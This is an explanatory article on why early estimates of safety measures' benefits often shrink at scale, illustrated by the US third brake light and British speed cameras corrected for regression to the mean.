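# Why early results from partial rollouts of safety measures often shrink

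## What it means for an early result to shrink

Safety measures usually reach the public in stages. A carmaker, a hospital group or a software company tries the measure on a small share of the people or places that will eventually get it, counts the accidents or injuries, and decides from the count whether to go on. Later and larger counts often show a smaller benefit than the first.

In an invented example, a delivery company fits 500 vans with an alarm that sounds when the driver gets too close to the vehicle ahead. Over a year those vans have 80 accidents, while 500 similar vans without the alarm have 100, so the company announces a 20% reduction in accidents. Other firms copy it, and eventually a law requires the alarm in every van. Some years later, statisticians using national records estimate the reduction at 5%.

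The measured reduction in accidents could have fallen from 20% to 5% for two different reasons. The alarm may have prevented only 5% of accidents all along, even in the pilot vans, with the rest of the 20% coming from luck or an uneven comparison. Or it may have prevented 20% of accidents at first, and then drivers began to ignore it.

If the first estimate was too high, nobody on the road has become less safe, and the later number is just a better measurement. If a real effect faded, people have lost protection they once had, and someone should repair the alarm. A company that confuses the two may redesign a device that works as well as it ever did, or dismiss as statistical noise the fact that its drivers have learned to ignore a warning. Both can also happen at once, in which case the company has to work out how many of the fifteen points came from each.

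### The vocabulary of measured effects

A partial rollout applies a measure to only some of the people, sites, vehicles or traffic it is meant for. A pilot is a partial rollout set up for learning. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, recommends pilots as a way to test a policy's design, delivery and outcomes at a smaller scale and in a controlled environment. Full use rarely offers a controlled environment, which is part of the reason early results often shrink.

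The baseline is the rate of harm without the measure, here 20 accidents a year per 100 vans. The effect estimate is the measured difference from that baseline. It may differ from the true effect, which nobody can observe directly because no van can drive the same year both with and without the alarm. Evaluators therefore need a stand-in for what would have happened without the measure, which *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the same guidance, calls the "counterfactual". The usual stand-in is a control group of comparable units without the measure, observed over the same period. In a randomised trial, evaluators assign units to the measure or the control group at random, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance.

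Chance can still have a considerable effect on the result. A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, given chance variation. With 80 accidents in one group and 100 in the other, the conventional 95% interval runs from about 40% fewer accidents to about 7% more. The later figure of 5% is well within that range, so the pilot and the national records are consistent. The company mistook the middle of a wide interval for the true effect.

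How much a result has shrunk can also depend on whether the change is measured in relative or absolute terms. A fall from 20 accidents per 100 vans to 16 is a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 4 accidents per 100 vans. In a very safe fleet with 2 accidents per 100 vans, the same 20% would prevent less than half an accident per 100 vans. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared trials of nudges (small changes in how a choice is worded or presented) published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large American government units, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, a relative increase of 33.4%, and by 1.4 points in the government trials, a relative increase of 8.0%. The government effect was about six times smaller in absolute terms but about four times smaller in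 relative terms, because take-up without a nudge was higher in the journal trials.

### Estimates that were too high from the start

Regression to the mean is the tendency of units selected for an extreme measurement to be closer to the average when measured again. *Implementation Science Workshop* notes that a very high blood pressure reading usually precedes a lower one, even if the patient takes nothing in between. If the patient did take a pill, people credit the pill for the drop. Officials who introduce a safety measure where last year's accidents were worst risk making the same mistake, which is hard to notice without an equivalent comparison group.

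The winner's curse is the overstatement that results from picking the best of several noisy measurements and reporting it as the result. If twenty people each toss a coin ten times, the best of them will probably get eight heads or more, but that person is unlikely to do as well next time. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the same problem for organisations that test several versions of a product or policy and adopt the top scorer. The winner may be better than the others or just lucky in its sample, so on average its score is too high. Taking the top scorer may still be a sound way to choose a version, but its score is not a reliable forecast of its benefit.

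Journals also favor successful trials. In DellaVigna and Linos's model, selective publication, made worse by small trials, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two sets of nudge trials, and differences in the nudges account for most of the rest. If that is right, most of the fall from 8.7 points to 1.4 was not caused by nudges wearing off.

Stopping a trial when the results look good exaggerates the benefit in much the same way. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials in which researchers looked at the data once, halfway through, and stopped if the benefit seemed large enough. About 47,000 trials stopped. The typical stopped trial had recorded 72 heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and showed a 55% reduction in risk when the true reduction was 39%. In simulations of much larger trials, with nearly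 600 events, the typical overestimate was only about 2 percentage points. Liu and Garrison suggest waiting for at least 250 events (the van company had 180), though their threshold rests on expert guesses about how often heart drugs work, and a treatment less likely to work would need more. The error was nearly always in the size of the effect, since fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a drug that did harm.

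Collecting more data does not remove volunteer bias, the error that arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. For years, American employers had evidence from comparing participants with non-participants that workplace wellness programmes cut medical costs. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2018) tested such a programme at an employer with over 12,000 staff, choosing at random who could join. Some 56% of those eligible did, and in the year before the programme began they had already spent less on medical care and lived more healthily than those who declined. Comparing everyone eligible with everyone in the control group showed no significant effect on spending, health behaviour or productivity in the first year. The study's confidence intervals ruled out 83% of the earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work.

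A second randomised trial, at another employer, a retail chain, also found no effect on health or spending, according to *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. J-PAL also raises the possibility that the employees with most to gain stayed away, in which case results from volunteers can make a programme look weaker than it would be if everyone took part.

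When harm is already falling, any measure introduced during the decline can look more effective than it is. *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions* (Chen, Hemming and colleagues, 2015) discusses a hospital safety programme during which nurses monitored deteriorating patients markedly better and wards used more hand-washing materials. Hospitals outside the programme improved just as much over the same years, so anyone looking only at the participating hospitals would have credited the programme with all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues do not conclude that the programme was useless. When infections are a concern across a whole health system, the control hospitals adopt many of the same remedies on their own, and the comparison can miss a real effect.

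A result can change because the way it is measured has changed. Hospitals can appear to improve when they alter how they collect or code their data, and a van company could create the same effect by telling drivers in the pilot to report only accidents above a certain repair bill. The measurement can also change after the pilot. If the national records include scrapes that the pilot left out, and the alarm doesn't prevent scrapes, the percentage reduction in accidents will be smaller even though the alarm works exactly as before.

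### Effects that differ or fade

Site selection bias is the error that arises when a measure works better or worse in the places that adopt it first than it does elsewhere. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* that hospitals and surgeons need experience with a new operation and a record of low mortality to take part in trials of it. An estimate from such hospitals can be accurate for them but too high for the average hospital. The bias can also make an estimate too low. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites a federal reading programme whose average effect was significantly smaller in hand-picked samples of school districts than across all the districts that received the money.

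Weaker implementation at scale changes the effect itself. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial run inside a national reform of teacher hiring. New teachers on fixed-term contracts from an international charity raised pupils' test scores significantly, but teachers on identical contracts from the government had no effect. Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap. The data suggested instead that bureaucratic and political opposition was responsible, because it delayed the reform and led officials to interpret the same contract terms differently. As far as anyone can tell, the charity's result was correct for the programme it ran, but the government did not manage to deliver that programme.

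A novelty effect is a real effect that fades as people get used to the measure. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives the example of phone notifications, which people respond to eagerly at first and later learn to ignore or switch off. The paper also describes a way to measure the fading, which is to give part of the group the feature later and compare their response with that of people who have had it for some time. The van company could do the same. If vans with a new alarm have 20% fewer accidents this year and vans from the original pilot have only 5% fewer, drivers have come to respond less to the alarm. If both groups have 5% fewer, the pilot figure was probably too high from the beginning.

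The causes sort as follows.

| Cause | Is the first estimate wrong? | Does the true effect change? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Yes | No |
| Winner's curse | Yes | No |
| Stopping at a favourable moment | Yes | No |
| Volunteer bias | Yes | No |
| General downward trend | Yes, if there is no control group | No |
| Changed measurement | Yes | No |
| Site selection bias | Only as a forecast for other places | No, but it varies from place to place |
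| Weaker implementation at scale | No | Yes |
| Novelty effect | No | Yes |

### Results that hold, and small effects worth having

Early effects do not always shrink. Online platforms run thousands of randomised experiments a year and keep some of them going for months, which makes them a good source of evidence on how effects change over time. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who agreed that novelty effects are common and that an effect seldom reverses direction. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Some effects grow. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. *Novelty and Primacy*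 (2021) uses the term "primacy effect" for growth of this kind that occurs as users learn how a change works.

These experiments measured clicks and subscriptions, with far more data than a safety pilot usually has, so they are weak evidence of how often luck inflates the result of a small trial. They are better evidence of how effects change over time.

A reduced effect may still be worth having. Pinterest found that a new badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run, which is still a gain. The estimated benefit of the third brake light on cars fell from 35% to 4%, and cars still carry it. A safety measure is worth buying if the smaller effect covers its cost. If the van alarm reduces accidents by 20%, it prevents one a year for every 25 vans; at 5%, preventing one takes 100 vans. If the alarm costs $40 a year per van, the cost of preventing one accident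 rises from $1,000 to $4,000. The alarm would still save money for a firm whose average accident costs $6,000, but a firm whose average accident costs $3,000 would have bought it because of the pilot result and lost money.

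## The third brake light: from 35% to 4%

Every new car sold in the United States since the 1986 model year has had a third brake light in the middle of the rear, usually higher than the other two. It is close to where a following driver normally looks, and it is hard to mistake for a turn signal. In reaction-time tests, drivers responded to it about 0.11 seconds sooner than to ordinary brake lights, which shortens their stopping distance by roughly five feet at 30 miles an hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated the light's benefit before requiring it and three more times by 1998. Each estimate was smaller than the one before. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, collected the earlier figures and tried to find out where the decline would stop.

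### Three fleet tests

The evidence for requiring the lamp came from fleets of working vehicles. TR News' *Rear Guard* (1989) describes the first large test, which began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area. Some taxis had the third light, some had one of two other new lamp arrangements, and the rest kept their standard lights. Drivers reported every crash, and researchers compared taxis of the same makes and models with similar drivers. Per million miles, the taxis with the third light had 54% fewer rear impacts while braking.

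NHTSA then repeated the test on drivers more like the general public. Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier (1981), in *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp*, followed 5,400 telephone company cars, half of them with the lamp, over 12 months and 55 million miles, and found a 53% reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, sponsored a third test on New York taxis. Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick (1981), in *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*, found that cabs with the lamp had about half as many rear-end collisions as the control group.

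All three tests had a control group over the same period, so a general decline in accidents can't explain the results. In an earlier experiment in San Francisco, taxis with a central amber light that signalled deceleration had 60.6% fewer rear-end collisions per mile than a control group, according to *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974).

The results of the three tests also appear in print as 36%, 35% and 34%. The higher percentages count only crashes in which the driver of the struck car was braking, because the lamp is lit only then. Kahane (1989), in *An Evaluation of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data*, calls these crashes "relevant" and puts them at about two-thirds of all rear impacts in the tests. If the control cars had 150 rear impacts, 100 of them relevant, a 54% reduction in relevant crashes would mean 54 fewer crashes, which is 36% of the 150.

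Kahane and Hertz give the range for relevant crashes as 48 to 54%, slightly wider than the range of individual results in the 1989 report. When the government announced the requirement, Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1983) reported "50 to 58 percent reductions in rear-end collisions" without mentioning that the figures applied only to braking cars. Comparing those figures with the final 4.3%, which covers all rear impacts, overstates how much the benefit shrank. The comparable starting point is about 35%.

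### The estimates after 1983

NHTSA's 1983 regulatory analysis rounded the fleet results down to a 33% reduction in all rear impacts. The lamp became compulsory on cars built from September 1985. The following summer, NHTSA investigators in 50 areas around the country reviewed police reports of collisions. Kahane (1987) used these reports in *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* to estimate a 15% reduction. In his 1989 report, he estimated an 11.3% reduction from a full year of records from 11 states, which included over 80,000 struck cars with the lamp. Canada's transport ministry obtained 10.5% for the same year with a similar method.

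For the 1998 report, Kahane and Hertz assembled ten years of police records from eight states, with about 300,000 rear impacts a year. That many crashes was enough to estimate the effect separately for each year.

| Data | Reduction in all rear impacts | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet tests, 1970s | 34 to 36% | not given |
| NHTSA forecast, 1983 | 33% | not given |
| 50 areas, summer 1986 | 15% | at least as wide as 7 to 22% |
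| 11 states, 1987 | 11.3% | 8.8 to 13.8% |
| 8 states, 1986 | 5.1% | 2.5 to 7.7% |
| 8 states, 1987 | 8.5% | 6.1 to 10.9% |
| 8 states, 1988 | 7.2% | 4.8 to 9.5% |
| 8 states, 1989 to 1995 | 4.3% | 2.9 to 5.8% |

The table has two different figures for 1986 and two for 1987. To see why, it helps to know how NHTSA calculated them.

### Counting crashes without knowing the mileage

The fleet tests had mileage records, but police files do not show how far each car has driven. Kahane used a car's other collisions as a substitute for mileage. A brake light should have almost no effect on whether a car hits the vehicle ahead or is hit from the side, so the number of those collisions indicates how much a group of cars was on the road and at risk.

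In the summer of 1986, cars of the 1985 model year, most of them without the lamp, had 1,860 rear impacts and 5,602 other collisions. Cars of the 1986 model year, all with the lamp, had 5,469 other collisions. If the lamp had no effect, they should have had about 1,816 rear impacts (1,860 × 5,469 / 5,602). They had 1,571, or 13.5% fewer. Owners had added a lamp to roughly one in ten of the older cars, which made the two groups more alike. Correcting for this raised the estimated reduction to 14.8%.

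The calculation assumes that, without the lamp, rear impacts would make up the same share of collisions in both groups. But that share depends on the cars' age. In Florida, rear impacts made up 23.4% of new cars' collisions but only 17.5% of fifteen-year-old cars' collisions. Kahane and Hertz suspect that as cars lose value, they pass to younger and more aggressive drivers, who run into things more often themselves, or to places with less traffic.

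This bias can easily be larger than the lamp's effect. In Florida's 1987 records, 1986 model-year cars had 7% fewer rear impacts than expected when compared with 1985 models, but 20% more when compared with 1980 models. An analyst who used only the second comparison could have concluded that the lamp caused crashes.

Kahane and Hertz therefore measured how the share changes with each year of age, leaving out the step from 1985 to 1986 models, and subtracted that change from their estimates. The Dutch researcher J. Theeuwes had declined to make such a correction because nobody had a convincing explanation for the pattern. Kahane and Hertz replied that the pattern biased the results whether or not anyone could explain it, and that his estimate of the benefit was too low because he had not corrected for it.

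To check whether their method could show a false benefit, they also applied it to neighbouring model years that both had the lamp or both lacked it, where the correct result is zero. Across 79 combinations of state and year, the average result was a spurious increase of about 0.2% in rear impacts. The average for the lamp itself was a 5.1% reduction. The spurious result was significantly different from zero in some individual years, but always much smaller than the lamp's effect.

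### Where the thirty points went

The fall from 11.3% to 8.5% is the easiest part to explain, because both figures describe 1987 and differ only in the analysis. In the 1989 report, Kahane had assumed that a car's age changes its mix of collisions by the same amount every year, about 4.9% in Florida. Later data showed that this was roughly right for cars between four and nine years old but much too high for newer ones. In 1987, the cars with the lamp and the closest models without it were nearly new, so the correction was too strong and inflated the benefit. Kahane and Hertz believe that a better correction would have brought the earlier estimate close to 8.5%.

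The 15% estimate from summer 1986 came from a small sample, and its confidence interval reached down to 7% or lower. The later estimate for the same year, based on about 25 times as many crashes, was 5.1%. The samples cover different places and months, but chance probably accounts for most of the difference between the estimates.

The remaining drop, from about 35% in the fleet tests to 8.5% in 1987, is by far the largest and the hardest to explain. One possible reason is that the two figures were based on different kinds of crashes. Fleet drivers reported every impact, including ones that caused no damage, while the police usually record a collision only if the damage exceeds a minimum, typically several hundred dollars. Kahane warned in 1987 that the two sets of data were not necessarily comparable. If a slightly earlier reaction is enough to avoid a light bump but not a hard collision,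 the lamp would have prevented a larger share of the crashes in the fleet data.

Kahane and Hertz doubt that this explains much. In the police data from 1989 to 1995, the lamp reduced injury crashes by 4.0% and crashes with only property damage by 4.3%, so severity seems to make little difference. Their argument is reasonable, but police files contain few of the very light bumps that the fleet drivers reported, and those are the crashes in question.

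Luck may have contributed too. The 1986 survey contained 1,571 struck cars with the lamp, about 15 times as many as the fleet tests, which implies that the tests had only about a hundred. If about 160 cars were struck in an equally large control group, a measured reduction of 35% would be compatible with a true reduction of roughly 15% to 50%, which does not include 8.5%. The three tests also had similar results, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole gap. That similarity does less to rule out a problem with the counting method, since all three tests used the same one.

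The choice of vehicles probably did not inflate the result. Two of the three fleets were city taxis, which spend their time around traffic signals, where the lamp worked less well. In later records, its long-term effect was 1.8% at signals and 6.1% away from them, presumably because a driver near a signal has other things to look at. Using taxis should therefore have made the lamp look less useful.

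The fleet tests and the later police data also differ on the time of day when the lamp helped most. TR News reports that in the Washington and telephone company tests the reduction was greatest at dawn, at dusk and at night. In the police data the lamp was about twice as effective in daylight as at other times, at 4.7% against 2.3%. Either the breakdown of the fleet results was mostly noise, or the fleet tests measured a different kind of crash. Either way, they were a poor basis for a national forecast.

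### Did drivers get used to it?

The remaining fall, from 8.5% in 1987 to 4.3% from 1989 onwards, is the part that looks like a real loss of protection. Kahane and Hertz used the same method and the same states throughout, so a change in measurement cannot explain it. The difference is 4.2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4, which gives a z value of 2.97. (The z value is the difference divided by its standard error, and without any real change a value this large would occur about three times in a thousand.)

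One possible reason, which Volkswagen's American subsidiary had raised in a 1987 letter to NHTSA, is that drivers might "acclimatize" to the lamp as it became common. Some of the evidence supports this novelty effect. In the 1987 data, Kahane found that the lamp prevented a larger share of collisions involving three or more vehicles (14.6%) than of collisions between two (9.8%), perhaps because drivers could see it through the windows of the car ahead. In the data from 1989 to 1995, the order was reversed, with 2.5% for three or more vehicles and 5.5% for two. The faulty age correction made the 1987 figures somewhat too high, but that would not reverse the order. A driver who has stopped paying attention to the lamps might still notice the one directly in front and miss the one two cars ahead. Kahane and Hertz mention another possibility, that taller vehicles and darker windows were blocking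 the view.

The 1986 figure does not fit the novelty explanation. If novelty made the lamp effective, the effect should have been largest in its first year, when the fewest cars had it. Instead it was 5.1%, barely above the long-term level, and then it rose. Kahane and Hertz call this the only result that differed from their expectations. The lamp was even rarer during the fleet tests, which produced the largest reductions, so it is hard to explain the low figure by supposing that drivers first had to learn what the lamp meant, as users sometimes do with a new online feature.

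The comparison also starts in 1987, the highest point in the series. This exaggerates the fall, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The average for 1986 to 1988 is 6.9%, which is 2.6 points above the later level. With the same standard errors, z is then about 2.5, so the decline is smaller but still significant.

An appendix to the 1998 report gives more reason for caution. It recalculates the effect by a simpler method, without assuming how a car's age affects its collisions. For 1991, for example, one version divides the rear impacts of five-year-old cars by the other collisions of six-year-old cars, then compares the result with the same ratio from 1990, when five-year-old cars did not yet have the lamp. By this method the reduction was about 7% in 1987 and averaged about 5% from 1989 to 1995. The z of 2.97 combines standard errors from this appendix with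 estimates from the main analysis. Using the appendix for both gives a z of only about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The appendix's largest reduction for any single year is in 1995, when the lamp should no longer have been novel.

Kahane and Hertz consider the two sets of estimates consistent and trust the main set more because it uses more of the data. They may be right, but the decline is clear in only one set, so the evidence for it is weaker than the z of 2.97 suggests.

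In an independent study, *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, Farmer (1996) compared insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 for 1985 and 1986 models and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions in the cars with the lamp. His yearly estimates declined steadily except in 1991, but they were too noisy to establish a trend. He concluded that any novelty effect was too weak for his data to detect. His average is close to the 5.1% that Kahane and Hertz found over their full ten years, so the size of the benefit is much less uncertain than how it changed over time.

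Comparing new users with old ones would work for the van alarm but not for the brake light, because the people who get used to the light are the drivers behind it, and they have already seen it on thousands of other cars. Light trucks provide a rough illustration. Pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles got the lamp between 1991 and 1994, when other drivers were already used to seeing it on cars. It reduced their rear impacts by 5.0%, which is close to the long-term figure for cars and consistent with the novelty explanation. But the confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 9.4%, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish the effect of a familiar lamp from that of a novel one.

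The evidence that the decline had stopped is better than the evidence for what caused it. From 1989 to 1995 the estimates fell by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which was not statistically significant. Kahane and Hertz took 4.3% as the permanent level but acknowledged that a slow further decline was possible.

In the years that Kahane and Hertz could measure one by one, fading therefore accounts for at most about 4 points of the total fall of about 30 since the fleet tests. Fading may also have contributed between the fleet tests and 1987, as the lamp went from being rare to being on about a quarter of the cars on the road. But the low figure for 1986 makes it unlikely that fading was the main cause, and most of the original 35% was probably never achievable in general use.

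### What 4.3% was worth

Kahane and Hertz calculated the savings from the long-term effect alone. Crashes in the United States caused about $52 billion of property damage in 1994, and about 29% of that came from crashes in which a car or light truck was struck from behind. Cutting those crashes by 4.3% would save $655 million a year once every car and light truck had the lamp. This assumes that the lamp works equally well in crashes that nobody reports to the police.

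The lamp cost $13.60 per vehicle over its lifetime, including replacement bulbs and the fuel to carry an extra pound. A few specially built trucks cost more. With 15 million new vehicles a year, the total came to $206 million. The US Department of Transportation estimated that each dollar spent prevented $3.18 in property damage. The lamp would pay for itself if it reduced rear-end crashes by only 1.4%. Even at 2.9%, the lower end of the confidence interval, it would prevent about $440 million in property damage a year.

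These sums leave out the 58,000 to 70,000 injuries that Kahane and Hertz expected the lamp to prevent each year. They found no measurable effect on deaths. In about half of fatal rear impacts, the striking vehicle was travelling at 55 miles an hour or more. In most of them, the struck car was not stopping, slowing or turning, so its brake lights were probably off.

NHTSA's forecast of the savings was much more accurate than its forecast of the effect. In 1983 it assumed a 33% reduction in rear impacts, but also no benefit in rural crashes and a low average repair bill, so it predicted savings of $434 million a year. If that sum was in 1982 dollars, like the cost estimates published with it, it equals about $670 million at 1994 prices. Kahane and Hertz estimated nearly the same savings, with light trucks included, from an effect less than one-seventh the size.

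## Speed cameras at accident sites

British police forces and councils put speed cameras mainly on stretches of road where people had recently died or been seriously injured. This is a sensible way to choose sites, but it means that regression to the mean can distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

### From eight areas to 38

Police in Britain began using speed cameras in 1992. The number of cameras grew slowly at first, because police forces and councils had to pay for them and for processing the fines. In April 2000 the government let eight pilot areas recover these costs from the fines, and a law passed in 2001 opened the arrangement to the rest of the country. By 2002–03, 24 areas had joined. The evaluation of the first four years covers 38 areas and more than 4,100 camera sites.

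UK Parliament's *Speed Cameras* (2004), a briefing for members, sets out the rules for choosing a site. A fixed camera required at least four collisions causing death or serious injury within a kilometre over the previous three years, and a mobile camera required two. These minimums applied to 85% of cameras. Speeding also had to be a problem at the site, and speed bumps or other engineering had to be unsuitable. The transport secretary, Alistair Darling (2004), said that about half the sites were older than the numerical rules. However, the earlier guidance had also directed cameras to places with a history of speed-related collisions.

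In the first results, from six of the eight pilot areas, the number of people killed or seriously injured at camera sites fell by 35%. After three years, with 24 areas taking part, Darling told Parliament that cameras had cut deaths and serious injuries by 40%. After four years, with 38 areas taking part, *The national safety camera programme*, by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, put the reduction at 42%. All three figures allowed for the general decline in casualties on British roads. The reduction in injury collisions of all severities was smaller, at 33% after three years and 22% after four.

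The figure for deaths and serious injuries did not shrink as the programme grew, but this does not confirm the pilot's result. The new areas chose their sites in much the same way as the old ones, and the evaluators measured the change in the same way, so any error in the first estimate would recur in the later ones.

The evaluators usually took the three years before a camera was installed as the baseline. In *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for the RAC Foundation (a motoring research charity), Allsop (2010) points out that many sites had qualified for a camera because of collisions in largely the same years. Gains and colleagues acknowledged that their headline figures did not allow for this overlap.

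### Why the worst sites improve without a camera

Suppose a county has many similar stretches of road, which average 4 collisions a year each. Some are more dangerous for lasting reasons, such as a blind bend, so their true rates differ. Let the variance of the true rates be 4, so that a stretch's true rate typically differs from the average by about 2.

Luck adds further variation, so a road with a true rate of 4 might have 2 collisions in one year and 6 in another. If collisions happen independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Luck therefore adds an average of 4 to the variance of the counts, bringing the total to 8.

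Let w be the share of the total variance that reflects lasting differences between sites, here 4/8 or 0.5. To predict next year's counts, an analyst can plot every site on a graph, with this year's count along the bottom and next year's up the side, and draw the best-fitting straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two counts (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the first. Luck in one year has no connection with luck in the next, so the counts vary together only because of the lasting differences. The covariance is therefore 4, and the slope is 4/8, which is w. Without a general trend, the line also passes through the point where both counts are average, so:

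expected later count = average + w × (observed count − average)

A site with 10 collisions this year is 6 above the average of 4, and half of such an excess persists on average. Without a camera, its expected count next year is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. If the police install a camera and 6 collisions occur next year, the before-and-after comparison shows a 40% reduction. Compared with the 7 expected without a camera, the reduction is about 14%. For a site with 1 collision this year, the expected count next year is 2.5, but the site doesn't get a camera, so nobody records the increase.

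The error is smaller when there are more collisions to count. Over three years, the same roads average 12 collisions, the variance of their true totals is 36 and the variance from Poisson noise is 12, so w rises to 0.75. Sites with 20 collisions in three years will average 18 in the next three, a fall of 10%.

Serious collisions are rarer, so chance has a larger effect on their counts. If one collision in five is fatal or serious, the three-year average is 2.4, the variance of the true totals is 1.44, the variance due to chance is 2.4, and w is only 0.375. A site with 4 serious collisions, the minimum for a fixed camera, can expect 3 in the next three years, a fall of 25% without a camera. The expected fall is larger for sites further above the minimum.

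### The correction in Appendix H

To apply the formula to a real road, an analyst needs the average number of collisions for roads of that kind. A busy road has more collisions than a quiet one, so a single average for the whole county would be wrong for both. The empirical Bayes method estimates the average from comparable sites. Analysts fit a model to roads without cameras, use it to predict the number of collisions at the site from features such as traffic and length, and combine the prediction with the site's own count in the proportions given by w.

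In an example from *Statistical Advice* (Maher, 2013), a report on Scotland's camera programme, a 3.3-kilometre stretch of rural road had 8 injury collisions in three years, while the model predicted 6.12 for a road of its length and traffic. The model implies a variance of 19.5 in the true totals among roads with that prediction, and Poisson noise adds 6.12, so w, the weight on the observed count, is 19.5/25.6, or 0.76. The adjusted baseline is 6.12 + 0.76 × 1.88, or about 7.55.

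Maher multiplied the baseline by 2.19 to account for the eight-year period after the camera's arrival and the decline in collisions throughout Scotland. This gives 16.5 expected collisions, but 10 occurred, a reduction of 39.5%. Without the correction for regression to the mean, the estimated reduction would have been 43%. The correction is small here because the site's count was not far above its prediction and because roads with the same characteristics in the model can differ considerably in their true danger.

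In Appendix H of the four-year evaluation, Linda Mountain and Mike Maher applied this method to part of the national programme. They needed extra data on traffic and junctions, which local partnerships supplied for only 216 urban and 101 rural sites. The model did not suit the rural sites, so they corrected only the urban ones, 52 with fixed cameras and 164 with mobile ones. Allsop gives their results.

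| Urban sites | Type of collision | Reduction, allowing for trend | Reduction, allowing for trend and regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | All injury | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed cameras | Fatal or serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile cameras | All injury | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile cameras | Fatal or serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction is much larger for fatal and serious collisions than for all injury collisions, as the formula predicts. Fatal and serious collisions fell by 54% across the 216 sites. Maher attributes 10 percentage points of this fall to the general trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras.

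He also gives the cameras' effect as 19%, the same result with a different denominator. For every 100 fatal or serious collisions in the baseline period, the general decline would have left 90, and regression to the mean would have reduced that to 56. The actual number was 46, which is 10 fewer than 56, or about 18% fewer (the difference from 19% is due to rounding). An evaluator who allowed only for the trend would have compared 46 with 90 and credited the cameras with a reduction of about half.

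### Which roads are comparable?

Allsop thinks Appendix H overcorrected, partly because the 216 sites were not typical of the programme. Two-thirds of those with fixed cameras were in Staffordshire, where deaths and serious injuries at camera sites rose by 5.2% in the main evaluation while they fell steeply elsewhere.

He is more concerned about the roads used to calculate the average. Mountain and Maher's model represented all classified urban roads in six counties and accounted for traffic, length and minor junctions. But engineers and police officers had picked the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, often from a longer list of candidates. Such roads are probably more dangerous than others with similar traffic and junctions. If so, the model's average was too low for these sites, and the method attributed to chance some collisions that would have continued.

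Suppose roads like the camera site in the invented county average 6 collisions a year, with the same variance of 4 in their true rates. Then w is 0.4, and the expected count after a year with 10 collisions is 7.6. The 6 collisions that occurred with the camera are then a reduction of 21% rather than 14%. Allsop quotes an analyst who would gladly allow for regression to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

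Allsop did not dismiss regression to the mean. Six partnerships had sent him counts for the baseline period and the three years before it. Had these sites followed the national trend, their deaths and serious injuries (or, in some areas, serious collisions) would have fallen from 757 to about 681. They rose to 910, so about a quarter of the baseline count was excess. For all injury collisions or casualties, the excess was about 8%. Some sites may really have become more dangerous, but selecting sites whose counts were high by chance would produce a jump in exactly the years that qualified them for a camera.

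Measurements of speed provide a separate check. A traffic survey covers many vehicles, so luck affects it much less than a count of three or four collisions. Average speeds fell by about 16% at urban sites with fixed cameras but by only 3.5% at urban sites with mobile ones. In studies of many kinds of road, the number of people killed or seriously injured varies with roughly the cube of average speed. Deaths and serious injuries should therefore fall by about 41% at the fixed sites, since 0.84 cubed is 0.59, and by about 10% at the mobile sites.

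Allsop weighed all this evidence to judge how large the real reductions in deaths and serious injuries were.

| Type of site | Reduction, allowing for trend only | Reduction expected from lower speeds | Allsop's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, urban | 46.8% | 41% | 35 to 40% |
| Fixed, rural | 62.4% | 22% | 30 to 50% |
| Mobile, urban | 34.9% | 10% | 15 to 30% |
| Mobile, rural | 33.8% | 6% | 15 to 30% |

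The ranges in the last column cover only Allsop's uncertainty about the central value. They are not confidence intervals, and he warns that including sampling error would make them much wider.

He estimated that cameras across the whole programme had spared 800 to 1,300 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004, while Gains and colleagues had put the number at 1,745. By his estimate, about half to three-quarters of the reported benefit was real. Cameras still looked like good value, with benefits of about £2.30 for every pound spent, compared with £2.70 in the official evaluation.

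### Leaving out the years that chose the site

Evaluators can avoid having to choose comparable roads by leaving the bad years out of the baseline. If several months pass between the decision to treat a site and the work itself, collisions in those months didn't influence the decision, so their rate should be close to the site's true rate. Maher describes a 1998 study he did with Mountain and a colleague that used this gap at 906 sites of road safety schemes. Collisions fell by 43% compared with the period before the decision, but by 23% compared with the gap.

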